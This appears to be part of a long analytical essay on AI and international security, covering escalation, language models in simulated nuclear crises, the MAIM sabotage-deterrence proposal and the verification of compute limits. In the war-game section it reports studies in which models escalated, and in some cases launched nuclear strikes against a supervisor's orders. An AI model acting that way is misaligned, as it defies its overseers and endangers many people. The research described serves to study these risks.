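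This is a good argument against expecting a successful first strike, but it does not settle whether better detection is dangerous. An attacker needs to be almost certain of success before it strikes, but a defender that merely doubts its weapons would survive may build more missiles, keep them ready to launch on warning, or give local commanders permission to fire. Each of these responses makes an accidental war more likely, even if the detection system never works well enough to use. Treaties no longer limit missile buildups between the largest nuclear powers. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, note that New START, which capped American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026.

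Governments may also use AI to understand an attack as it happens. Fujimoto and Benz describe an American programme, JADC2, that aims to gather battlefield data, analyse it with AI and speed up commanders' decisions. One of its priorities is to connect the nuclear command system. Faster analysis could give a president more time to think, or the armed forces might expect a faster decision, which would leave the president with no extra time.

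### Language models in simulated crises

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues tested what language models would do if they made such decisions themselves. In each game, eight copies of a model each led an imaginary country for 14 turns. The countries could negotiate, trade, send messages, launch cyberattacks, invade or use nuclear weapons, and another model described the consequences. Some games began peacefully, and others with an invasion or a cyberattack.

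All five models escalated, sometimes suddenly and without obvious warning. Violent and nuclear actions were much rarer than peaceful ones, but most of the models took some. A version of GPT-4 without the usual training from human feedback was the worst, so ordinary safety training probably helped. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues that found similar behaviour in 12 newer models. Better reasoning did not prevent it, and some models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

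*AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, simulates a nuclear crisis more closely. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games in pairs, each leading a nuclear-armed state. Every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

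At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, but all-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model ever surrendered or gave in to its opponent, even when losing, and threats led to counter-threats more often than to retreat. GPT-5.2 was cautious in open-ended games but escalated sharply as a known deadline approached. This effect of deadlines is worrying if faster AI progress gives governments less time to react.

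These games only weakly predict real behaviour. Nobody dies in a simulation, and a model may treat it as a game to win or a story that needs a dramatic ending. Twenty-one games among three models are also a small sample, and all three models are now well behind the most capable ones. Most importantly, the games lack a fair comparison with people, who also escalate in war games. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) gave a US–China crisis to national security experts and to language models, and found that their choices were broadly similar, although they differed on particular actions.

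Officials may ask a language model for advice and assume that a polite, careful assistant will also be careful about war. This danger is more likely than a nuclear power letting a model decide when to fire, which none has announced it will do. The experiments give officials good reason to test their assumption before a crisis, with the model they plan to use.

### Gains that calm a rivalry

Stronger models also help defenders, and this could eventually matter more than the help they give attackers. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued that growing investment on both sides can favour the attacker at first and the defender later. Software flaws show how. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each find any given flaw with probability x. The defender repairs what it finds, so the attacker can use about

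100 × x × (1 − x)

flaws. When x is 10 percent, that is 9 flaws. It rises to 25 when x is 50 percent, then falls back to 9 at 90 percent and to 1 at 99 percent. Better AI makes the program less safe up to the halfway point and safer after it.

The calculation assumes that defenders search as hard as attackers and install their repairs at once, but many hospitals and power companies do neither. A laboratory can improve the odds by giving defenders a new model before releasing it to everyone else. Open models take four to seven months to catch up, which gives defenders time to use it. In this case, an American lead could protect other countries, including China, if the laboratories shared the repairs.

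Better monitoring can also calm a rival. A government has less reason to panic if it can see from satellite images that the other side's missiles have not moved, and AI could help inspectors check an agreement. But the same images can guide an attack, so monitoring is most reassuring when it reveals preparations for war without giving the exact position of every missile. Faster safety research has fewer drawbacks of this kind. If automated researchers like those in Anthropic's August experiment fix a fault that would have made agents attack the wrong network, both countries are less likely to suffer an accidental crisis.

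### "The Manhattan Trap"

People who want to race usually expect much more from AI than better hacking. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman grant their strongest assumption, that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage. They argue that this makes racing self-defeating, because the greater the advantage, the more reason a rival has to stop anyone else from gaining it.

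Some researchers warn that even if a race to superintelligence leads to neither war nor loss of control, whoever controls the superintelligence could hold more power than courts, elections and legislatures can check. A democracy that won the race might therefore lose its own institutions.

Some invented numbers show where this argument can fail. Suppose a government values winning at 100, a rival's victory at −50, a war at −100, and an agreement that neither side will race at 0. It has an even chance of winning a race, so racing without a war is worth 25 on average. If the race leads to war with probability a, it is worth

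25(1 − a) − 100a = 25 − 125a.

Racing is then worse than an agreement if the chance of war is above 20 percent. With a prize one tenth as large, so that winning is worth 10 and losing −5, the threshold is only about 2 percent. A larger prize therefore makes a government willing to accept more risk, and racing is self-defeating only if the rival's willingness to fight grows even faster. Katzke and Futerman have a plausible reason to think it would, since the rival's survival is at stake, but they have not measured it. A rival that doubted the prize or could not tell how close the leader was might do nothing.

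The case for a democratic lead instead compares racing with a world in which the United States holds back and China does not. In the example, that outcome is worth −50, so it would be better to race unless the chance of war were above 60 percent. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei combined chip controls and a military lead with an offer from a coalition of democracies to share the benefits of AI with countries that joined it or stopped competing. The offer matters because it reduces what a laggard loses by coming second, and so its reason to fight.

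The two sides therefore disagree less about the dangers than about whether China would keep an agreement. Advocates of a lead also need it to be large enough to deter a rival but not so large that the rival feels desperate, and nobody knows what size that is. Export controls may be a less dangerous way to hold a lead than faster development, since they slow the rival without making American laboratories hurry, but the rival may see them as a step towards its defeat.

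### If adoption is slow

Both positions assume that a better model quickly makes a country more powerful. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish inventing AI methods from using them in products, and both from the much slower process of people and organisations changing how they work. Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and jobs around it, not just replace a steam engine. If AI spreads in a similar way, a laboratory's six-month lead gives its country very little extra power.

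In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding similarly argues from the history of great powers that countries gain most from a general-purpose technology when they spread it through the whole economy, even if they did not invent the most advanced version. Germany led in chemistry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States trained more engineers who could apply machinery across many industries and became the leading economic power. Japan later dominated parts of the electronics industry without overtaking the United States. Ding also finds that China is much better at producing new technology than at spreading it.

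This view makes the race less frightening, because benefits that accumulate over decades, and that several countries can enjoy at once, give nobody a reason to start a war this year. The view also suggests that China's AI+ Initiative, which emphasizes using AI in industry, is aimed at the more important contest.

The argument is weaker for military power in the short term. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis, and Hegseth has ordered the Pentagon to adopt new models within 30 days of release. Even if most of that effort fails, a few skilled users could still use new models for hacking, which needs no new factories. Slow adoption can make this danger worse, because an attacker can use a new model on the day it comes out, while thousands of companies and agencies take months or years to repair their systems. A country that leads in AI may therefore give its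 rivals reason for alarm long before it gains much lasting power.

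## Deterrence by threatened sabotage

A government alarmed by a rival's lead in AI could sabotage the rival's project instead of going to war or waiting for it to succeed. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using the threat of such sabotage to keep the peace. Under its scheme, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state that makes a bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, which should deter it from trying. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI.

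### From espionage to air strikes

Like *The Manhattan Trap*, the argument starts from the premise that a superintelligence project threatens a rival's survival whether the project's owners keep control of the AI or lose it. Hendrycks and his co-authors therefore expect the rival to act early. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) doubt that Russia, for instance, would believe an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully.

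A rival would start with espionage to learn how far the project had got. It would then move to covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run, and then to open cyberattacks. If those failed, the rival could bomb data centres or the power plants that supply them, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the less severe measures gives the other side a chance to back down before anyone dies.

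MAIM is partly a forecast. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that intelligence agencies and cyber commands already spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it as part of their job. The recommendations are meant to make this sabotage more predictable. States would announce which kinds of project they could not tolerate and how they would respond. They would learn to tell a dangerous project from one that serves consumers. They would build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and avoid fortifying them heavily, because a rival might see that as preparation for a bid for dominance. Inspections would eventually replace some of the spying.

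The name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers don't attack each other because the victim could still strike back. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, list seven features that made nuclear deterrence effective, such as that an attack is unmistakable and the victim knows who launched it. They find four of the seven missing from MAIM and the other three doubtful. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM works by preemption, not revenge, so it needs neither proof of who attacked nor weapons that survive a first strike. That answers part of the list, but MAIM still needs a trigger that both sides can recognise and an attack that works.

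### When sabotage pays

A state that is considering an attack has to weigh what it would prevent against what it would provoke. In simplified form, sabotage pays if

chance the rival succeeds × chance sabotage stops it × loss if the rival succeeds > cost of retaliation.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the rival has a 30 percent chance of success, sabotage stops half of such projects, the rival's success would do the attacker 100 units of harm, and retaliation would do 10. Sabotage then prevents an expected 0.3 × 0.5 × 100 = 15 units of harm, which is more than retaliation would cause, so the attacker gains from it. If the rival's chance of success is only 10 percent, sabotage prevents 5 units and leaves the attacker worse off. With these numbers, the attacker gains only if the rival's chance of success is above 20 percent.

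Nobody outside the project knows which side of the threshold it is on. If the attacker's analysts see a 60 percent chance that the project is of the first kind and a 40 percent chance that it is of the second, the rival's average chance of success is 22 percent, sabotage is worth 11, and the attacker goes ahead. Four times in ten, it hits a project it would have left alone had it known the truth. If the analysts reverse their odds, the average falls to 18 percent, sabotage is worth 9, and the attacker holds back. Four times in ten, it then lets through a project it would have wanted to stop. A modest change in an intelligence estimate can therefore determine whether there is an attack.

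An attacker with perfect information would strike only projects close to superintelligence. A state that is far from it can therefore make an attack less likely by letting rivals inspect its projects, while a state that is close has reason to hide them. As a result, secrecy makes rivals suspicious, even when a company is only protecting its trade secrets.

### Seeing a rival's progress

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold thinks such mistakes are likely. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), he argues that governments watch chips, compute and data centres, but that a new algorithm or a more efficient way of learning can matter as much. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025 for this reason. Progress may also come too fast for spies to report it, and in too many laboratories for them to watch. Spying can make matters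 worse, since an agent sent to measure a rival's progress could also steal its methods. In Arnold's example of a false alarm, China stockpiles chips for a national cloud service and Washington concludes that it is racing to superintelligence.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs could lead states to attack early or by mistake, but they argue that this is not an objection to MAIM in particular, because the same fears would exist without it. They also note that most projections put the time from fully automated AI research to superintelligence at months or years, which would leave time to react.

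Abandoning MAIM would not end the fear, but a declared policy of sabotage could still increase it, because each government would know that the other had plans ready. Events in 2026 also suggest that months may not be long enough. OpenAI's pretraining began to accelerate in February, but outside researchers learned of this only when the company published its figures in November. Foreign intelligence services may have known earlier, but a rival relying on public evidence would have been nine months late.

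### Where the red line lies

Deterrence also requires the other side to know what it must not do. In *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, writing in his own name, sets out seven conditions for deterrence. A state must be unable to take the forbidden step without crossing the red line, and its rivals must be able to monitor that line and communicate it clearly. The rivals need the means and the evident will to carry out their threat. The threat must outweigh what the state would gain by going ahead, and the state must respond to incentives.

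Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AIs designs the next generation with no human researchers. Abecassis thinks this is too late, because a state might turn such a fleet into a decisive weapon before anyone could respond. AI also takes over research one task at a time, so a developer can keep advancing toward the line without ever taking a step large enough to justify an attack. Drawing the line earlier is difficult too, because a model that is good at ordinary programming is also good at AI research.

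In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a vague red line can still deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not specified how destructive, and no rival has tested the threshold by taking down the power grid. A state could also use small acts of sabotage to warn a rival that it had gone too far.

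The comparison with power grids is weaker than it looks. Everyone can tell whether a grid is down, and countries have no routine reason to attack each other's grids. AI companies, however, automate their own research every day because it is profitable. Amodei already considers recursive self-improvement to be under way. People still direct the work, so the stricter line that Hendrycks and Khoja drew has not been crossed, but a rival abroad would struggle to tell when human researchers no longer mattered.

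### Whether sabotage only delays

A developer that discovers a corrupted training run can restart from the last good copy. Malicious code that destroys chips would probably not reach all of them before somebody cut the power. Abecassis reports that in two series of tabletop exercises, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects. Both kept advancing, but more slowly. He had not yet seen a game in which hacking or even missiles stopped AI development altogether.

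This matters to the racing state as well as to its attacker. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to that state, the project costs 10, and it would succeed if nobody interfered. If sabotage stops half of such projects, racing is still worth 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40, while giving up is worth nothing. Sabotage would have to work more than 90 percent of the time to make giving up the better choice. RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr argued in 2025 that a state that halts its project loses roughly what it would lose to a successful attack, so it may as well continue. The attacker could threaten further punishment, but that would mean hitting targets unrelated to AI, which is much closer to ordinary war.

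Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without stopping every project. A state determined to go ahead would have to spend money on defences instead of research, and its rivals could infer its intentions from its refusal to negotiate. This is a more modest claim than saying that MAIM deters states from racing. It implies that MAIM would slow a race down, and the value of the delay depends on what happens during it.

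An attack can slow a country's nuclear progress but also lead it to put more effort into building a bomb. In June 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor near Baghdad, before it had started operating. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that Iraq lost the reactor and was pushed towards a slower and more difficult technical route, but that the attack also prompted it to start a secret weapons programme. Khidir Hamza, a scientist on that programme, later claimed that it grew from 400 people and $400 million to 7,000 people and $10 billion. Hamza's reliability is disputed, but other evidence supports his general account of a large expansion. Iraq still had no bomb when the 1991 Gulf War ended the programme, and inspectors learned how large it had been only after the war.

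Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, secretly damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant by changing their speed while the operators' screens showed normal readings. It probably broke about 1,000 of some 9,000 machines by early 2010, and the MIRI essay's figure of 11 percent comes from this estimate. Iran replaced them within months. American officials told the *New York Times* in 2012 that the wider sabotage campaign had set Iran back 18 months to two years. Ivanka Barzashka, in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), considered the evidence of damage inconclusive and thought the worm might have benefited Tehran on balance.

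Israel's open attack on Iraq's reactor destroyed it but made Iraq more determined. The hidden attack on the centrifuges at Natanz did much less damage and did not lead to a war. Neither attack ended the nuclear programme. A developer could repair a corrupted training run fairly quickly, as with the broken centrifuges, but a bombed data centre, like the reactor, would take far longer to replace. Unlike either nuclear programme, though, a trained model can survive as a single copy stored elsewhere. Bombing the data centre would then destroy the means of running the model at scale but not the work that went into it.

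Even so, a delay that barely matters in a nuclear programme could matter a great deal in AI. A delay as long as the one Stuxnet caused would create the extra year or two Amodei wants, provided the delayed project used the time for safety work and the attacker did not use it to catch up.

### Dispersed and hardened projects

A state that expects sabotage can prepare for it. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that developers could spread training across many sites, put data centres underground, or move the work elsewhere after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the largest data centres use too much hardware and give off too much heat to bury easily. They add that security at most laboratories is lax, and that fixing these weaknesses would take much time and effort and make the developer less competitive.

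For now, the second view seems closer to the truth, because so much computing power sits in a few enormous sites. But the scheme gives every developer a reason to spread it out. Partial success could be worse than none, because if projects became very resistant to hacking and other covert sabotage, rivals could threaten only missile strikes. *Against racing to AGI*, which is sympathetic to deterrence as a way of slowing both sides, calls this situation dangerously unstable. Rivals would no longer have the cheap, reversible steps that were supposed to give a government time to back down.

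The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in early 2026 gave the first real evidence of what an attack on a commercial data centre does. Amazon confirmed that drones had directly hit two of its sites in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged infrastructure at a third, in Bahrain (Bloomberg, *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026). The company reported structural damage, lost power, and flooding from the water used to fight fires (Fortune, 2026). According to The Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*, Reuters called the strike in the Emirates the first known case of military action disrupting a major American technology company's data centre. Drone activity disrupted the Bahrain site again later in March.

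Iran's Revolutionary Guards later claimed, in July, that they had hit an Amazon data centre in Bahrain with a cruise missile, but this remains unproven. Bahraini officials said they had intercepted the attack, and International Business Times' *Iran Claims Cruise Missile Strike Amazon Data Infrastructure In Bahrain* (2026) reported that Amazon had not confirmed any damage and that its status page showed no change in service.

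The March strikes show that cheap weapons can put a data centre out of action for months. Amazon's damaged sites in both countries were still offline in mid-September, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). Amazon limited the effect by moving customers' work to other regions. A company training a frontier model could do the same only if it had a similar number of idle chips or was willing to take chips from its customers.

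But these were cloud facilities in small countries within easy range of Iran, and there is no public evidence that anyone was training a frontier model in them. Iran was also already under attack. The strikes are therefore weak evidence of whether a country at peace would bomb a rival's laboratory, or of what the rival would do next. They do weaken Wildeford and Delaney's 2025 argument that governments regard missile attacks on data centres as unthinkable.

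### Retaliation

In the inequality, the attacker's expected loss from retaliation was 10, which could represent a 10 percent chance of a war in which it would lose 100. At a 20 percent chance, the expected loss is 20, and sabotage is not worthwhile even against the more advanced project. The leading state can therefore protect its project by making retaliation more likely. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a very damaging cyberattack. They describe a strategy in which the United States commits in advance to massive retaliation, hardens its data centres and hides its progress. They consider this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines.

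Each side would then be trying to deter the other from acting first. Hendrycks and Khoja are correct that a state can stop a project anonymously, but the sabotaged country could still retaliate, and it might do so against a state that had nothing to do with the attack.

Rehman and his colleagues called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja mainly reply that the real provocation is for one country to build superintelligence alone. They apply the same words to the pursuit of total dominance, and regard sabotage as self-defence. They expect governments to adopt this view as the stakes become clearer, just as they came to accept a nuclear doctrine that would have sounded absurd in 1930. Perhaps they will, but a government under attack will decide whether the sabotage was self-defence by its own view of who started the conflict.

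In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja likened MAIM to the continuing American effort to preempt Iran's nuclear programme. That effort did not produce a stable standoff, and about five months later the United States and Israel were at war with Iran. A single case can't settle whether MAIM would be stable, and Iran, unlike China, has no nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

The danger also extends beyond the United States and China. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge that a state with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer war if it lost hope of disrupting the leading states' projects or stealing their models. An understanding between the United States and China about red lines would not reassure Russia, which would be falling behind both.

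### RAND's alternative

Mazarr's later essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* restated the case that he, Rehman and Mueller had made at RAND. They doubted that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. They also thought intelligence would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, and warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". The first objection depends on the attacker's aim. An attacker would need to hit hundreds of targets to cripple a country's whole AI industry, but perhaps only a handful to interrupt its largest training run.

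Mazarr proposes "Resilient Equilibrium" in place of MAIM. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would watch Chinese progress closely and invest enough to avoid falling far behind. Above all, it would disperse, defend and duplicate its AI infrastructure, so that no attacker could expect a first strike to succeed. Mazarr concedes that the two governments trust each other too little for promises alone to work.

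Mazarr and Hendrycks give opposite advice about fortifying data centres because their forecasts differ. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, unevenly across fields, so that no single moment offers anyone total dominance. If so, protected data centres make both sides feel safer. If AI research instead accelerates very suddenly, the same protection shields whoever is about to pull ahead, and rivals have a reason to strike before it is finished. The acceleration of 2026 makes a sudden jump somewhat easier to imagine, although turning a better model into better weapons still takes time.

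Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour resilience, together with defences against new AI-enabled weapons. They say explicitly that their strategy neither tries to win the race nor restricts the pace of progress. The strategy may make war less likely, but it gives safety researchers no additional time, whereas MAIM attempts both to reduce the risk of war and to give researchers more time.

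### Time, secrecy and haste

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* puts the chance that deterrence by sabotage would succeed at about 25 percent. This is the product of three estimates: a 70 percent chance that China would expect a sole American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60 percent chance that China would then carry out attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would then back down. All three are one researcher's judgement, and raising each to 80 percent would double the result. Because the second step requires actual attacks, the estimate mostly covers cases in which sabotage has happened, not cases in which the threat was enough.

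A threat of sabotage that fails to stop an AI project can make the project less safe. Suppose a project needs 12 months, and rivals who can see it have a 5 percent chance of destroying it each month. Its chance of surviving to completion is 54 percent. If its developers add six months of safety testing, that chance falls to 40 percent. If they instead skip the testing and hide the project well enough to cut the monthly risk to 1 percent, it rises to 89 percent. A developer in this position has a strong reason to hurry, but a stronger reason to hide the project. It would also have reason to keep its safety evaluations secret, because they describe what its models can do.

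Hendrycks and Khoja propose aiming the threat of sabotage at the most dangerous methods. If rivals attacked only projects that fully automated their research, and left slower and more open projects alone, caution would become the safer course. The design is sensible, but it assumes that rivals mainly fear recklessness, and a careful project that ended in total dominance would threaten them too.

Safety research can prevent an attack only when the attacker has some reason to believe that a rival that kept control of its AI would treat it tolerably. Suppose the inequality has the same 30 percent chance of success and 50 percent chance that sabotage works. Suppose also that the attacker would lose 100 if the rival's AI escaped control, but only 40 if the rival kept control, because the attacker expects to survive as a weaker power. If the rival has a 50 percent chance of keeping control, the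 attacker's average loss is 70 and sabotage is worth 10.5, slightly more than the 10 the attacker would lose by attempting it. If safety research raises the chance of control to 90 percent, the average loss is 46, sabotage is worth 6.9, and the attacker holds back. But if the attacker would also lose 100 to a rival that kept control, sabotage is worth 15 however safe the AI is.

Warnings about superintelligence have a similar double effect. Persuading leaders of the danger may make them more willing to agree to limits, but it also makes the loss they would attack to prevent seem larger. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examined when AGI might tempt states into war. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, concluded from their work that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI.

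Deliberately weak security also creates safety risks. Delaney observes that supporters of MAIM should not want laboratories to reach the highest level of security, because rivals must be able to see and disrupt their projects. The same gaps would help a criminal group steal a dangerous model. A state can give inspectors access without leaving its networks open to everyone, but it must first agree to inspections.

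On this evidence, the threat of sabotage is more likely to encourage secrecy and haste than to gain useful time, as long as each side must guess at the other's progress. It could do more good by enforcing limits that both sides had accepted and could check. Abecassis would set those limits much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Rivals could then see a violation well before anyone had a dangerous model, and attacking the hardware would cause a longer delay. But such limits would also hold back a great deal of harmless and profitable AI, and a government unwilling to accept that loss in a treaty has little reason to accept it under threat.

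## Checking that rivals keep to agreed limits

A threat of sabotage can support an agreement only if each side can tell when the other has broken it. Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping to agreed rules. The parties first need a rule whose violation can be observed. Inspectors then have to find the chips, establish what they are computing, and test the resulting models. Finally, the parties need a response that makes cheating not worthwhile. A cheater has to defeat only one of these steps, since one hidden building full of chips makes honest reports from all the other buildings worthless.

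### A rule that inspectors can check

A limit on the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in a training run is easier to check than a ban on "dangerous AI". The operations need specialised chips, which come from a few factories and draw a lot of power. Such a ban would be nearly useless as a checkable limit, because the parties would argue about which systems were dangerous until one caused harm. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* lists other possible rules. A developer might have to get each AI system onto an approved list before using it, even internally, but to enforce this, inspectors would have to know what the company runs. Alternatively, governments might ban uses such as fraud and covert influence campaigns, but inspectors would then have to know what a company's customers ask for.

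Training compute is only a rough measure of capability. A rule that counted only pretraining would have missed most of what Moonshot added to Kimi K3.1 Pro through reinforcement learning. A developer can also train a small model on a large model's answers, which gives it some of the large model's abilities with far fewer operations. The parties would have to agree on what counts towards the total before anyone could measure it.

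### The compute in a large training run

Suppose an agreement bans training runs above 10^26 operations. One of Nvidia's H100 chips performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, so a run of that size takes

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds.

To finish this run in 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), a company needs about 32,000 chips. Including cooling and networking, each chip uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts and the whole site about 45 megawatts, as much as some 37,000 American homes. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000. At that price, the chips for this run cost about $1 billion.

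Scher and colleagues cite research showing that the compute needed for a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of about three each year as developers have improved their methods. If that continues, a developer will be able to reach the same capability with much less compute.

| Years after signing | Operations for the same result | Chips for a 90-day run | Power | Price of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
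| 0 | 10^26 | 32,000 | 45 MW | $1 billion |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 10,700 | 15 MW | $330 million |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,600 | 5 MW | $110 million |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 400 | 0.6 MW | $12 million |
| 7 | 4.6 × 10^22 | 15 | 0.02 MW | $460,000 |

After two years, a developer can legally build what the agreement was supposed to prevent, using a ninth of the permitted compute. If it uses the full allowance, it can build something that would have taken 9 × 10^26 operations on the day of signing. To keep the permitted capability constant, the parties would have to cut the limit by two-thirds every year. Inspectors would then have to watch smaller and smaller sites, which far outnumber large ones.

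The threefold rate is an average, and progress can come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2 on its own, equal to nearly two years of progress at the average rate. If the requirement fell tenfold a year, 320 chips would be enough after two years. A fixed limit can therefore be useful for a year or two, but not for decades unless somebody also slows the improvement in methods.

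### Finding the chips

Cottier and Bye's satellite study of Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia suggests that governments can already find the largest sites without anyone's permission. But the study's high and low estimates of the site's computing capacity differ by about 105,000 H100 equivalents, enough for three training runs of 10^26 operations at once. Satellites therefore can't show whether a site holds more chips than its owner has declared.

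Inspectors can count AI chips. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) examined this and other methods in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements about AI Development*, a 2024 report. MIRI's *Summary* of March 2026 proposes visits like those under the START nuclear treaties, in which inspectors would count chips, look for tampering and install cameras. Such visits need no new technology and could start almost immediately, but only at sites that a government has declared or somebody else has found.

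Even a small gap in the count matters, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total. If a country has a million H100 equivalents and inspectors account for 99 percent of them, the missing 10,000 could complete the 10^26 run in about 290 days now, or an equivalent run in 32 days two years from now. This is why Scher and colleagues reject tracking only newly made chips. Voluntary registration won't be enough either, because Washington and Beijing would each assume the other was hiding chips.

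Tracking chips is already difficult for a government acting alone. According to IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, the US agency that enforces export controls was struggling in July 2026 to check where American chips went. It had a small budget and outdated technology, and even the $450 million that the administration requested for 2027 would not fully make up the shortfall.

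Chips could report their own location instead. A server sends a chip a signal and times the reply. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem more distant, but cannot make the signal travel faster. An inspector can narrow down the area by using several servers in different places. The chip identifies itself with a secret key, which MIRI warns a well-resourced attacker could extract from current chips. Another device near the declared site could then answer in the chip's place.

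A cheater could also avoid large sites by using distributed training, in which groups of chips in different buildings work on the same model and exchange updates over a network. The 32,000 chips in the example could sit in 32 buildings, each holding 1,000 chips and drawing 1.4 megawatts. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, prudently assumes that developers will be able to do this with little loss of efficiency, so inspectors have to cover small data centres as well as large ones. This is one of the report's four deliberately pessimistic assumptions.

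More buildings also give inspectors more chances to catch the cheater, and each building needs staff who might talk. If each of the 32 has an independent 5 percent chance of being discovered, the chance that all of them stay hidden is 0.95^32, or 19 percent. This calculation overstates the chance of discovery if a trick that hides one building hides them all, but it shows why small size alone doesn't keep a covert project hidden.

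### Establishing what the chips are doing

Owners use the same chips to train models and to run finished ones (inference). The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that an inspector standing next to a computer learns almost nothing about which of these it is doing without special tools.

One way to check for large training runs is to measure a data centre's activity from outside. Chips in a large pretraining run work in step and repeatedly exchange huge amounts of data, while the activity of chips serving customers varies with demand. MIRI suggests that inspectors record the power use and network traffic of samples of permitted work, then look for anything different. Limits on the connections between chips could also make large runs impractical. But a cheater can disguise a run's pattern by adding useless work. Reinforcement learning is even harder to detect, because the model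 spends much of its training attempting tasks, which looks like ordinary use from outside.

A stricter method is to have the data centre log its work and then repeat part of it on hardware that both sides trust. Suppose the owner falsifies 1 percent of the entries to hide forbidden training. If inspectors repeat n entries chosen at random, they find at least one false entry with probability

1 − 0.99^n,

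which is 95 percent when n is 300. That is very little work for a site that runs millions of jobs. At the Inner Mongolian site, 1 percent of the capacity is about 800 chips, which would need almost ten years for a run of 10^26 operations. Catching cheating on that scale is therefore strict enough for now, though in two years the same chips could get an equivalent result in about 13 months.

Inspectors can check a log of computations by repeating them, but this only works if the log is complete and the repeated computations give the same answer. Chips can round numbers slightly differently, so inspectors have to tolerate small discrepancies, and a careful cheater might hide something within them. To catch work that never reaches the log, inspectors need some independent record of what enters and leaves the chips.

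That record could come from new parts inside the chips or from separate devices, such as monitors on the network cables. Harack and colleagues prefer separate devices. A new chip feature might need the cooperation of Nvidia and Huawei, and it would be years before enough of the world's chips had it. A rival might also suspect that the feature secretly did something else, since nobody can examine the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. Monitors are simpler, so older factories could make them and both sides could inspect them. Harack and colleagues think developers might need as little as several months to design and install them, but acknowledge many unanswered questions about the cost and difficulty of using them on a large scale.

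Some of this equipment exists as a prototype. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes the company's pilot system, which taps the network of a rack of Nvidia H200 chips and repeats some of their computations. Amodo proposes combining such systems with intelligence gathering, audits and whistleblowers. The pilot is a useful start, but monitoring a rack whose owner wants the test to work is much easier than monitoring a data centre with tens of thousands of chips, run by a government that wants to cheat.

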